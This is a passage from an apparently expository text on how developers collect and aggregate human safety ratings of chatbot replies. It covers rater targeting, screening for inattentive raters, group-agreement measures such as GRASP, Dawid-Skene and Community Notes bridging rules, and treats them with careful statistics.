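Another way to use a limited budget is to match raters to topics. *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a pilot where a large, varied panel rates a small sample. For each kind of content, the developer finds the demographic group that most often calls it unsafe. Later items of that kind go to small panels that reserve a set number of places for that group. Choosing the group this way suits a developer who wants to miss as few harms as possible. A developer with a different aim would need a different measure, such as GRASP's index of whether disagreement follows group lines.

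Parrish and colleagues tested the idea by simulation, using the ratings in DICES-350. In each of 1,000 runs, they used 50 conversations as the pilot and the other 300 as the test. Each test conversation received five ratings, at least three of them from the group that had flagged that kind of content most often. A single "unsafe" rating made the verdict "unsafe". The reference standard also had a low threshold, counting a conversation as unsafe if at least 10% of the full pool of raters had flagged it.

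Panels of five drawn at random from the same pool caught 79.5% of the unsafe conversations (their recall), while the targeted panels caught 83.0%. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that were unsafe by the reference standard, fell from 96.5% with the random panels to 96.3% with the targeted ones. In a test of 300 conversations, this amounts to about ten more unsafe ones caught and one more false alarm.

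If five raters each have a 10% chance of flagging a conversation, all five will miss it 59% of the time. Replacing three of them with people who have a 20% chance reduces that to 41%.

It is less clear that the targeted panels judged better. The reference standard came from the same raters, so the targeted groups helped determine which conversations counted as unsafe and were then credited in the simulation with finding them. The result shows that a well-chosen panel of five can reproduce more of a large panel's objections, but it is not independent evidence that those objections were correct.

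The low threshold also makes the precision figures look better than they are. Under it, 92% of the conversations counted as unsafe, so a rule that flagged everything would have had 100% recall and 92% precision. Among the few conversations that counted as safe, the share wrongly flagged rose from about 35% to 38%. When Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold to 15%, 80% of conversations still counted as unsafe. In that version, recall rose by 3.1 points and precision fell by about half a point.

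The whole procedure used 7,500 ratings, compared with 42,000 if every rater had rated every conversation. But the pilot accounted for 6,000 of the 7,500, and the same budget would have paid for 21 raters on each of the 350 conversations. Targeting therefore saves money only when the main job is much larger than the pilot. It may also increase the burden on some raters, because if a group is most sensitive to attacks on its own members, that group will see more of them.

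### Screening raters without losing sincere dissent

Every large project also needs a way to remove raters who aren't paying attention. Developers often do this by comparing each rater's answers with the majority's, or with experts' answers to sample items. Most of the annotation managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement among raters because outsiders expected it, even though they knew it didn't prove the labels correct.

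Agreement is a good guide when the question is factual. In *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025), 94 workers answered questions about images from car cameras, such as whether an object was a human being. The researchers built a model to predict which answers would differ from the majority's, using each worker's record, the difficulty of the image and how long the worker had gone without a break. In a simulation, cancelling the ratings most likely to differ from the majority removed more than 35% of the ratings and preserved over 99.9% of the majority labels.

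The theory behind the method assumes that each worker is more likely to be right than wrong, so a minority answer is usually a mistake. This is reasonable for questions about pedestrians, where only 4.2% of answers differed from the majority, but less so for borderline harms, where, as perspectivists point out, the dissenters may understand the harm best. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting answers may contain useful information, but they measure success by whether the majority's label survives, so removing every dissenting opinion about a set of jokes would count as a perfect result.

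Suppose 100 raters judge 80 clear items and 20 jokes about a religious minority. Ten of the raters belong to that minority and find all the jokes harmful, while most of the others find them harmless. Each of the ten agrees with the majority on 80 of the 100 items. A careless rater who reads 60 items properly and guesses on the other 40 will also agree with the majority on about 80. No cutoff based on this score can remove the careless rater and keep the ten. If the developer removes all of these raters, the remaining data may contain no objection to the jokes.

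Comparing raters with experts has a similar weakness. In DICES, even the raters' majority verdict matched the experts' labels on 66% of conversations. OpenAI's researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers when they hired raters for InstructGPT. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a similar test applied to DICES could have excluded raters who shared the majority's opinion.

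A fairer check would also consider the item being rated. Parrish and colleagues credit CrowdTruth, an earlier family of methods for collecting ratings from crowds, with emphasising that the rater and the content need to be considered together. In screening, this would mean penalising a rater less for dissenting on an item that divides the whole panel. But it would do little to protect the ten raters in the example, because a 90 to 10 split looks like a clear item that a few raters got wrong.

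The checks on speed and uniform answers in DICES don't depend on agreement, so they are less likely to remove people for their opinions. They can still remove someone who reads quickly, or miss someone who takes their time but guesses. Some inattention may be temporary. In the larger *Minority Reports* dataset, workers disagreed with the majority less at first, then more as they kept working without a break, so shorter sessions might help more than dismissing people.

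Developers can also check whether dissenters agree with one another. In the example, the ten raters agree on all 20 jokes, whereas two people guessing between "harmful" and "harmless" would agree on about half. This check requires several raters from the same group to judge the same items, and a panel of three rarely includes enough of them.

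## Measuring whether disagreement follows group lines

In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of 104 raters (59%) called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters.

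Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to the exchange, which is plausible. But they picked this conversation as an illustration, and in a set of 350 conversations, some will divide any two groups by chance. To show that disagreement generally follows group lines, researchers need to measure agreement across the whole set and rule out chance as the explanation.

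### Krippendorff's alpha

The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, even when some of them skip items. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of ratings of the same item that differ. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, the share of pairs that would differ if the same ratings were assigned to items at random. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. A negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

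Suppose three raters judge four items as harmful (H) or safe (S), in two different datasets.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | D_o | D_e | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | HHH | HHS | SSS | SSS | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Dataset B | SSS | SSH | SSS | SSS | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

Each item has three pairs of ratings, so each dataset has 12 pairs. In both datasets, two of the 12 pairs differ, a rate of 0.17. Dataset A contains five H ratings and seven S ratings. Two of these ratings drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 5 × 7 / (12 × 11), or 0.53, so the raters disagreed far less than they would by chance. Dataset B contains only one H, and the same calculation gives 0.17, which equals the observed rate. Its raters agreed on most pairs only because almost every rating was "safe".

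### Agreement inside and outside a group

In *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used alpha to build a test for group differences, in a framework later named GRASP. Agreement within a group is alpha calculated from only its members' ratings. Agreement across groups has the same form, except that each pair of ratings comes from one member and one outsider. The group association index is the first figure divided by the second.

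An index of 1 means that members agree with one another about as much as they agree with outsiders. Above 1, members share a view that outsiders hold less often. Below 1, members agree more with outsiders than with one another, so the group label is a poor guide to how they judge. The ratio needs both kinds of agreement because high agreement within a group may only mean that the items are easy for everybody, and low agreement across groups may only mean that they are hard.

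Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether an index could have arisen by chance. They shuffled the raters' demographic profiles, so each person kept all their ratings but received someone else's age, gender and ethnicity, and then recalculated the index. They repeated this many times and counted how often a random group of the same size produced a value at least as extreme as the real one. Because each person's ratings stay together, the test does not treat one person's 350 ratings as 350 independent pieces of evidence.

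They applied this index to the 104 reliable raters of the smaller DICES set. No age or gender group had a significant index, and the highest were 1.05 for Millennials and 1.07 for men. Among the five ethnic groups, only Latine raters stood out, at 1.14. Grouping raters by both ethnicity and gender produced larger differences.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
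|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.312 |

The test is necessary because a small group can have an extreme index by chance. Multiracial women, in the last row, have the most extreme index in the table, but there were only four of them, and random groups of four produce values like that fairly often. The other five groups in the table were significant at the usual 5% level, as were Latine raters as a whole. That is six of the 20 groups tested, when we would expect one or two by chance alone. After correcting for the number of tests, only the index for White men remained significant.

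The firmest result in the analysis comes from nine raters, all White men. The permutation test shows that nine raters drawn at random from the 104 would be unlikely to be this cohesive, but it can't establish that these nine resemble White men in general.

Agreement was also low everywhere. White men disagreed with one another about 78% as often as chance would predict, and with outsiders about 83% as often. An index of 1.26 therefore indicates a slight tendency to judge alike, far short of consensus. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that other measures show more agreement, since on average about 70% of a group's members chose its most common answer. But most ratings were "safe", so much of that agreement would arise even if raters weren't responding to the conversations.

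A difference in threshold can also push the index above 1. Suppose two groups rank conversations identically, but one is 20 percentage points less likely to call each conversation unsafe, averaging 30% against the other's 50%. The lenient group's index is then 1.19 and the strict group's is 1.00, because alpha divides observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, which is 0.42 within the lenient group but 0.50 between the groups. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for the whole panel, and Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the men's cohesion to this leaning. Part of their high index may therefore reflect a higher threshold for reporting harm rather than a different view of which conversations are worst.

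Even a difference in threshold matters to a developer who uses majority verdicts. When each group's most common answer is its verdict, alpha is 0.80 between men and women, but only 0.55 between White raters and all other raters.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also propose that recruiters judge how much a trait matters by the highest index found for any group within it. Ethnicity crossed with gender ranks first on this measure and age ranks last, so they conclude that varying raters' ages may be less crucial. This advice is weak because the highest of ten values from small groups will usually exceed the higher of two values from large groups, even if the traits are irrelevant. They also did not test age crossed with ethnicity, partly because some of those groups were too small.

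### Splitting a rating into its parts

GRASP takes one group at a time, so it can't separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of being young if most of the women on a panel are young. Nor does its index reveal whether a group is stricter or more lenient. Multilevel models can do both. They treat the rating that rater *j* gives item *i* as a sum:

rating = baseline + item effect + rater effect + trait effects + interactions + remainder

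The item effect is how unsafe everyone tends to find that conversation. The rater effect is how strict that person is across all conversations. The trait effects are differences that people of the same gender, age group or ethnicity share, and interactions are differences that appear only when traits occur together. The sum gives a score on a hidden scale, and two cut-off points divide the scale into "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe".

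Including a separate effect for each rater protects against mistaking one person's strictness for a group difference, as shuffling whole people does in GRASP. If one Indigenous woman is unusually strict, the model can attribute this to her individual effect, and it attributes the strictness to the group only if other Indigenous women show the same pattern.

The remaining disagreement still has several sources. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide rating error into the item's difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies, and situational noise such as tiredness or distraction. Unless people rate the same item twice, that noise can't be separated from their sincere reactions to particular items.

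Interactions between traits can matter even when neither trait matters alone. Suppose women in one ethnic group are 10 percentage points stricter than the men in it, while women in another group of equal size are 10 points more lenient than the men in theirs. Averaged over both groups, women and men are equally strict, so a model without interactions would show no effect of gender. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" in 1989 for the broader idea that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can face forms of discrimination that members of only one do not.

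Homan and colleagues found something close to this pattern when they fitted multilevel models to both DICES sets together, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 overall ratings. Ethnicity alone made no clear difference for the main groups once the model accounted for the other traits. Gender alone probably made some difference, but the estimated chance that it was a large one was only 38%. Ethnicity and gender had stronger effects in combination. South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call one unsafe.

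This may also explain why Asian women in the GRASP results agreed with one another less than with outsiders. If the category "Asian" combined women from two groups that lean in opposite directions, one would expect low agreement among them.

The results for age are harder to use because the paper contradicts itself. According to its text, each step up in age group comes with about 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but a chart caption says that "unsafe" ratings fall with age. Ratings of the conversation about the lynching tree fit the text, since 67% of the oldest raters called it unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest.

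The biggest differences came from the phase of data collection. South Asian raters called 63% of conversations safe in the first phase and 11% in the third, a far larger change than among White raters. Homan and colleagues interpret this as heightened sensitivity to the third phase's conversations. But the third phase also had different raters, all in the United States, whereas the first phase's raters were in both India and the United States. A change in who the South Asian raters were could have caused some of the drop.

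Adding interactions improved the model's predictions only slightly. Traits and collection phase together explained 28.1% of the variation in ratings without interactions and 29.7% with them. Because collection phase had such a strong influence, neither figure measures what demographics alone explain. With a separate effect for each item and each rater included, both versions explained 60.4% of the variation. A model with only those effects and no demographic information explained 58.8%, so traits mostly accounted for differences between people that the rater effects had already captured.

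### How much traits explain in PluriHarms

DICES records little about its raters beyond a few demographic facts, and its conversations were not chosen for being divisive. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms, published in January 2026, to address both limits by collecting detailed information about raters and using prompts meant to divide them.

They began with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. For a prompt about illegal gun sales, the series started with the legal steps for buying a firearm and ended with a request for a smuggling guide. Other models tagged the resulting 62,612 prompts with the harmful actions, harmful effects and human values they involved. A search algorithm then selected 150 prompts that covered a wide range of topics, with 64% from the three middle levels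 of the harm scale and only 2% from the two ends.

Li and colleagues recruited 108 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and excluded eight who failed attention checks. The remaining 100 each rated all 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help trafficking children. The researchers asked raters to imagine that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. Raters also answered questions about their background, moral views, values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

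The selection worked reasonably well. A prompt's intended harm level correlated at 0.59 with people's harm ratings, and disagreement was greatest for prompts at middle-to-high levels. One of the most divisive prompts was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the variance in ratings, a measure of their overall spread, each kind of information could explain.

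| Information in the model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and their interactions | 6.9% |

The prompt features that raised ratings the most were signs of immediate and tangible danger, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime. Psychological and social harms were associated with lower ratings. Raters gave higher ratings if they had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often. Men, more educated raters and more liberal raters gave lower ratings.

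Li and colleagues argue that traits may still matter despite explaining only 2.3% of the variance, because the design limits what traits could explain. Every rater saw every prompt, so raters' traits can't explain why everyone scored one prompt higher than another, and differences between prompts make up much of the total variance. If differences between raters' average scores accounted for only 10% of the variance, for example, 2.3% would be nearly a quarter of everything traits could explain on their own. They add that including traits clearly improved the model's fit.

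The point about the design is right, and it applies to any study that compares traits with content in this way. The evidence that the traits have a real effect is weaker. As Li and colleagues describe them, the models of rater traits included a separate effect for each prompt but none for each rater. This risks treating the 15,000 ratings as independent when they came from only 100 people, an error that GRASP and Homan and colleagues guard against. The model behind the 6.9% figure had 24 terms for traits and combinations of traits. Even if none of these were related to harm, fitting them to 100 people would be expected to explain about 24% of the differences between those people's averages (24 / 99). Some of the 6.9%, and some of the statistical significance of individual traits, could therefore be due to chance in which 100 people took part.

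Rater traits may also affect judgements of some kinds of content more than others. In PluriHarms, ethnicity did not usefully predict how strict raters were overall, but White raters responded more strongly than others to prompts involving harm to children, crime or self-harm. These effects were small. A model with prompt features, rater traits and their interactions explained about 30% of the variance, only a few percentage points more than prompt features alone.

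Most of the variance remains unexplained. Li and colleagues could explain about 39% when they used a language model's internal representation of each prompt instead of their hand-picked prompt features. Much of the rest presumably comes from noise and from how particular people react to particular prompts. A rater's other ratings help predict some of these reactions. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100 after seeing 100 of that person's other ratings, compared with about 25 points after seeing the panel's average ratings for the same 100 prompts.

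### From groups to individuals

An average for a group can be accurate and still describe many of its members badly. The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals think or do from facts about their group. Black and White raters differed sharply on the lynching tree conversation, but someone who guessed that every Black rater would call it unsafe and that no White rater would do so would still be wrong about 16 of the 48 people.

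In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing people's groups helps predict their ratings. They used about 112,000 ratings in which 5,002 Americans marked social media comments as toxic or not. They started with a language model that had a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. In a control version, they shuffled people among the groups at random but kept the groups' relative sizes.

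The shared layers made no significant difference for any group. On a 100-point score that gives toxic and non-toxic answers equal weight, predictions for women scored 62.2 without group information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with randomly shuffled groups. For men the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The shuffled groups serve as a control because extra layers might improve a model merely by making it larger. If the true groups carried useful information, the model that used them should have scored higher than the one that used shuffled groups.

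Orlikowski and colleagues are cautious about generalizing this result. Their models had already learned from about 20 ratings per person, so group membership could help only by adding information those ratings lacked. It might still provide a useful first guess for someone whose ratings are unknown. They also tested one trait at a time, which would hide the combinations that Homan and colleagues found. The comments covered toxicity in general, and the researchers expect group membership to help more with content that targets the groups in question, as in the conversation about lynching.

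*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) offers a way to reconcile results like these with the group differences in DICES. The researchers had language models predict whether particular raters would find a text offensive, with and without a description of the rater. They used three datasets, including DICES, and measured how well the models predicted the judgements of individuals, of groups, and of everyone who had rated an item.

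The rater descriptions barely improved predictions for individuals. Untrained models, which received only instructions, scored 58.7% without the descriptions, 58.9% with them, and 58.8% when also told to reason about how the rater's background might bear on the text. Guessing would score 50%. Models trained on the datasets did slightly worse with descriptions than without. But when the untrained models had descriptions and reasoned about the rater's background, their error in predicting what share of all raters would object fell by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Predictions for groups improved by less.

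Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing each judgement into a baseline common to everyone, a shift associated with the person's demographics, and a personal remainder. Demographics can't predict the remainder, which dominates any single judgement. Averaging over *n* people from the same group divides the variance of the remainder by *n* but leaves the shift intact, so the average of a hundred judgements reveals a small group difference that can't be seen in one.

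The reasoning is sound, but it probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. A model that receives only the text gives one yes-or-no answer for each item, so its predicted share of objectors is always 0% or 100%, which will be badly wrong on any divided item. Descriptions of different raters make its answers vary, which is enough to pull the predicted share away from the extremes. When Wang and colleagues scored only whether the models matched the majority's verdict, the gain was much smaller, from 67.3% to 69.0%. They also found that descriptions reduced the models' tendency to underestimate disagreement. Without descriptions, the models predicted that 37% of the items would draw objections from fewer than 10% of people, when the true figure was 17%. With descriptions, the prediction fell to about 26%. Part of the benefit may thus come from prompting the model to allow for disagreement,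 whichever demographics are described. Giving the models shuffled descriptions, as Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled their groups, would separate these explanations.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues also tested this more directly, without relying on any model's predictions. They looked only at differences between people rating the same item, which removes the limit that Li and colleagues blamed for their low figure. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of that variation in any of the three datasets, or more than 1.7% in DICES. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

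Small shares like these can reflect differences that matter, because yes-or-no answers vary so much from person to person. If a trait divides raters into two equal halves and opinion overall is evenly split, the share of variance it explains is the square of the gap between the proportions of each half that call an item harmful. The 1.7% in DICES would correspond to a gap of about 13 percentage points, with perhaps 43.5% of one half and 56.5% of the other saying so. Knowing a person's half would raise the chance of guessing their answer correctly from 50% to only 56.5%. But two large panels, each drawn from a different half, would usually reach opposite majority verdicts.

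## Rules for turning ratings into one verdict

When groups of raters tend to rate differently, the verdict can depend on how the developer combines their ratings. Suppose twelve raters judge a chatbot's reply. Two of the nine raters in group A call the reply harmful, as do all three in group B, which makes up 10% of the population. The table applies four rules to these ratings, with a cutoff of 50%.

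| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 / 12 | 42% | Acceptable |
| Equal weight to each group | (22% + 100%) / 2 | 61% | Harmful |
| Weight by population | 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 100% | 30% | Acceptable |
| Flag if any group has a majority | A: 22%, B: 100% | B has a majority | Harmful |

### Whom each rule favours

Liao and colleagues describe majority voting, or a variant of it, as the most common way to combine repeated ratings. It treats raters as interchangeable, which is reasonable if they are all looking for the same right answer and are about equally good at finding it, or if the panel is representative. The rule favours whichever group has the most seats. In the example, group B has a quarter of the seats, two and a half times its share of the population, solely because of how the developer recruited raters.

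Weighting by population corrects for this by counting each A rater three times as much as each B rater. This weighting favours large groups. Even if every B rater judges an output harmful, the verdict is "harmful" only if more than 44% of group A agrees.

Equal weighting does the reverse, so each B rater counts three times as much as each A rater. If group B is unanimous, one objection from group A is enough for a "harmful" verdict. A developer might defend this by arguing that both communities have to live with the chatbot and neither should be able to outvote the other. But the verdict depends on how the developer divides the raters into groups. Suppose the developer splits group A into groups of five and four, each with one objector. The three groups' objection rates are then 20%, 25% and 100%, which average 48%, so the same twelve ratings now produce an "acceptable" verdict.

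The any-group rule suits harms that mainly affect one group, but it favours whichever group objects most, whatever its reasons. A religious group that considered every reply about evolution harmful could have them all blocked. The rule also produces more false alarms as the number of groups grows. If 20% of people in every group would call a reply harmful, a majority of three random raters from one group will call it harmful about 10% of the time. With three raters from each of ten groups, this will happen in at least one group 67% of the time.

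Coyne thinks weighting by group may be appropriate if raters supply evidence or have authority, but is probably unnecessary if they only extend the designers' judgement. None of the weights can make up for a small sample. If group B's true rate were 29%, the lowest rate consistent with three unanimous raters, the equal-weight figure would be 26% instead of 61%.

### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

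A cutoff of 50% is right only if letting a harmful reply through is exactly as bad as blocking an acceptable one. Let *p* be the probability that a reply is harmful, C_miss the cost of sending a harmful reply, and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Then

expected cost of sending = p × C_miss

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_block

Blocking a reply has a lower expected loss than allowing it when p, the probability that the reply is harmful, is greater than C_block / (C_miss + C_block). C_miss is the loss from missing a harmful reply, and C_block is the loss from blocking an acceptable one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a harmful reply is four times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the threshold is 20%.

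The formula can also be used in reverse. A threshold of *t* implies that a missed harm is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a wrongful block, whether or not the developer intended that ratio. Blocking crude jokes only when 60% of raters object implies that a missed harm is two-thirds as bad as a wrongful block. The 10% threshold that Parrish and colleagues used in their simulation of targeted panels implies that a missed harm is nine times as bad.

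In the twelve-rater example, all three averaging rules would classify the reply as harmful at a threshold of 20% and as acceptable at a threshold of 65%. The choice of weights changes the verdict only for thresholds between 30% and 61%. If a developer sets a low threshold for a very dangerous kind of content, the choice of weights may therefore make no difference.

The share of raters who object isn't necessarily the probability that a reply is harmful. Suppose harmfulness is a matter of fact, harmful and acceptable replies are equally common, and each rater independently gets the answer right 70% of the time. If seven raters call a reply acceptable and five call it harmful, the chance that it is harmful is only 16%. A developer who blocks replies with more than a 20% chance of being harmful should send this one, but would wrongly block it by treating the 42% of raters who objected as that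 chance.

If "harmful" instead means that readers would feel demeaned, the formula can directly use the share of the reply's readers who would feel that way. Sending the reply harms each of those readers, and blocking it deprives each reader who would have found it useful. Equal weighting would then be correct if half the reply's readers belonged to group B. A developer who thinks a slur hurts its targets more than bystanders can assign a greater harm to the targets in the formula, which is easier to examine than an adjustment to the votes.

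### Estimating each rater's reliability

Another approach gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The best-known method is the Dawid–Skene algorithm from 1979. Chew and colleagues describe it as estimating the true labels and the raters' reliability together, so the developer doesn't need any correct answers in advance.

Suppose the same twelve raters judge 100 replies. Sixty-two are plainly acceptable, and nobody objects to them. Twenty are plainly harmful, but each rater carelessly misses two of them. On each of the other 18, the panel divides as in our example, with all three B raters and two of the nine A raters objecting. The A raters' objections are spread evenly, so each A rater objects to four of the 18.

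1. Estimate the labels. The simplest start is the majority verdict, which makes 20 replies harmful and 80 acceptable, including all 18 divided ones.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their ratings with those labels. Every rater catches 18 of the 20 harmful replies, or 90%. Each A rater wrongly flags four of the 80 acceptable replies (5%), and each B rater wrongly flags 18 (22.5%).
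3. Estimate the labels again, using the error rates. The odds that a reply is harmful start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A "harmful" rating from an A rater multiplies the odds by 18 (0.90 / 0.05), but one from a B rater multiplies them by only 4 (0.90 / 0.225). An "acceptable" rating from an A rater multiplies them by about 0.105 (0.10 / 0.95). For a divided reply, the odds become 0.25 × 18² × 4³ × 0.105⁷, which is less than one in a thousand.
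4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. Here they hardly move, and all 18 divided replies remain acceptable.

Group B looks unreliable only because of the 18 disputed replies. The algorithm counts the group's objections as false alarms because the majority disagrees, then gives its objections less weight as a result. The B raters' perfect agreement with one another doesn't help them because the model allows only one true label per reply, so it can't represent a view that some raters share and others reject. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) observe in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that in models of this kind a reliable rater is one who agrees with the consensus.

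The algorithm doesn't always side with the majority, however. If it starts from the share of raters who object, each divided reply begins with a 42% chance of being harmful, and the same 1,200 ratings lead to the opposite answer. All 18 divided replies are judged harmful, the B raters look almost perfect, and each A rater appears to have missed 16 of 38 harmful replies. The algorithm multiplies the three B votes together as if they were independent, and the two scattered A votes are enough to make the verdict "harmful". If no A rater had objected to the divided replies, both starting points would have led to "acceptable".

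The ratings alone therefore can't show whether group B is unusually perceptive or simply mistaken. Developers who use the algorithm should run it from several starting points and check whether the raters it scores as less reliable belong disproportionately to one group. GLAD, a later model, also estimates how difficult each item is, so it can attribute some disagreement to a hard item instead of a poor rater, but it still estimates a single true label for each item.

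Chew and colleagues propose an alternative in which the true label can differ between raters. Group B's objections can then be correct for group B, and a rater makes an error only by departing from their own considered view. They also offer a way to test whether ratings look more like attempts at one shared truth or a mixture of individual ones. A developer could use this test before deciding whether Dawid–Skene is appropriate, though they demonstrated it on a language-inference dataset rather than on judgements of harm.

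### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging rules look for support from raters who usually disagree. The largest working example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. A note originally needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters to appear publicly. In February 2022, the company replaced this supermajority rule with a bridging algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out in *Birdwatch*, named after the feature's original title. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

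predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this user is. The user's viewpoint is f_u, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one side. Their product raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without data on which party anyone supports. The remaining term, i_n, is the support for the note that viewpoint and leniency can't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

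The algorithm sets all these numbers to minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors and a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of μ, i_u and i_n, but only 0.03 times the square of the viewpoint terms, f_u and f_n. Because of this difference, the algorithm uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as it can, and i_n becomes large only when people with different viewpoints all find the note helpful. Wojcik and colleagues made this choice because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than withholding a good one, so the penalties, like the cutoffs, reflect a judgement about the harm that errors do.

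A note counts as helpful and appears publicly if i_n is at least 0.40. It counts as unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower, and "needs more ratings" if i_n is between those cutoffs. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives the same cutoffs. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran the May 2026 version of the official code and still measured helpfulness by i_n.

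The formula can also be applied to ratings of harm. Suppose past ratings place every A rater at a viewpoint of −1 and every B rater at +1, all twelve raters are equally lenient, and raters call an average reply harmful 20% of the time (μ = 0.2). Applying the published penalties to each rating gives the following scores.

| Raters who say "harmful" | Share of panel | Score (i_n) | Result with a cutoff of 0.40 |
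|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 in A, 0 of 3 in B | 75% | 0.26 | Undecided |
| 7 of 9 in A, 2 of 3 in B | 75% | 0.44 | Harmful |
| 2 of 9 in A, 3 of 3 in B | 42% | 0.34 | Undecided |

The top two panels have the same number of objectors, but only the one with objectors on both sides passes the cutoff. The third row is our original example. Without the penalties, its score would be 0.41, the equal-weight average (61%) minus the baseline (20%). In this simple case, bridging is therefore equal weighting with a stricter cutoff and with groups based on the raters' past behaviour instead of their demographics.

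"Undecided" is a common result. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs ten ratings to count as helpful, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Even among human-written notes that have reached ten ratings or already received a status, about 10% are rated helpful and 9% unhelpful, so roughly four in five remain undecided.

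A social network can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot's developer has to send a reply or block it. The default for undecided replies therefore determines whom a bridging rule favours. If the developer blocks only replies that both groups call harmful, one group can never block a reply that the other doesn't mind. If the developer sends only replies that both groups call acceptable, either group can block what the other wants to read.

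Community Notes has the first problem on a large scale. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings. They found that the algorithm identified the main political divisions in many countries and favoured notes with support across them, as its designers intended. As a result, notes about four recent elections in the US, the UK, France and Germany were less likely to appear than other notes. A bridging rule is least likely to reach a verdict on the most divisive content, which would often include borderline harms.

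The evidence that bridging selects better notes is encouraging but limited. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points. However, the researchers used this same survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's advantage. A later survey found a 26% reduction but had no supermajority notes for comparison.

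Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

They also found signs that raters' behaviour changed with the rule. After February 2022, raters split less clearly into two opposing camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. A banner had told raters that majority rule no longer applied, so they may have adjusted how they rated. Other changes on the platform could also explain the shift, since everyone switched to the new rule at the same time. If raters do adapt, a developer can't reliably predict a new rule's effects by applying it to old ratings.

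Bridging algorithms can also judge raters by consensus. The 2022 version calculated provisional verdicts and removed raters who had matched them less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar check on note writers removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. A provisional verdict requires support from more than one side, so one political camp can't set the standard alone, but the filter can still exclude people whose objections nobody else shares.

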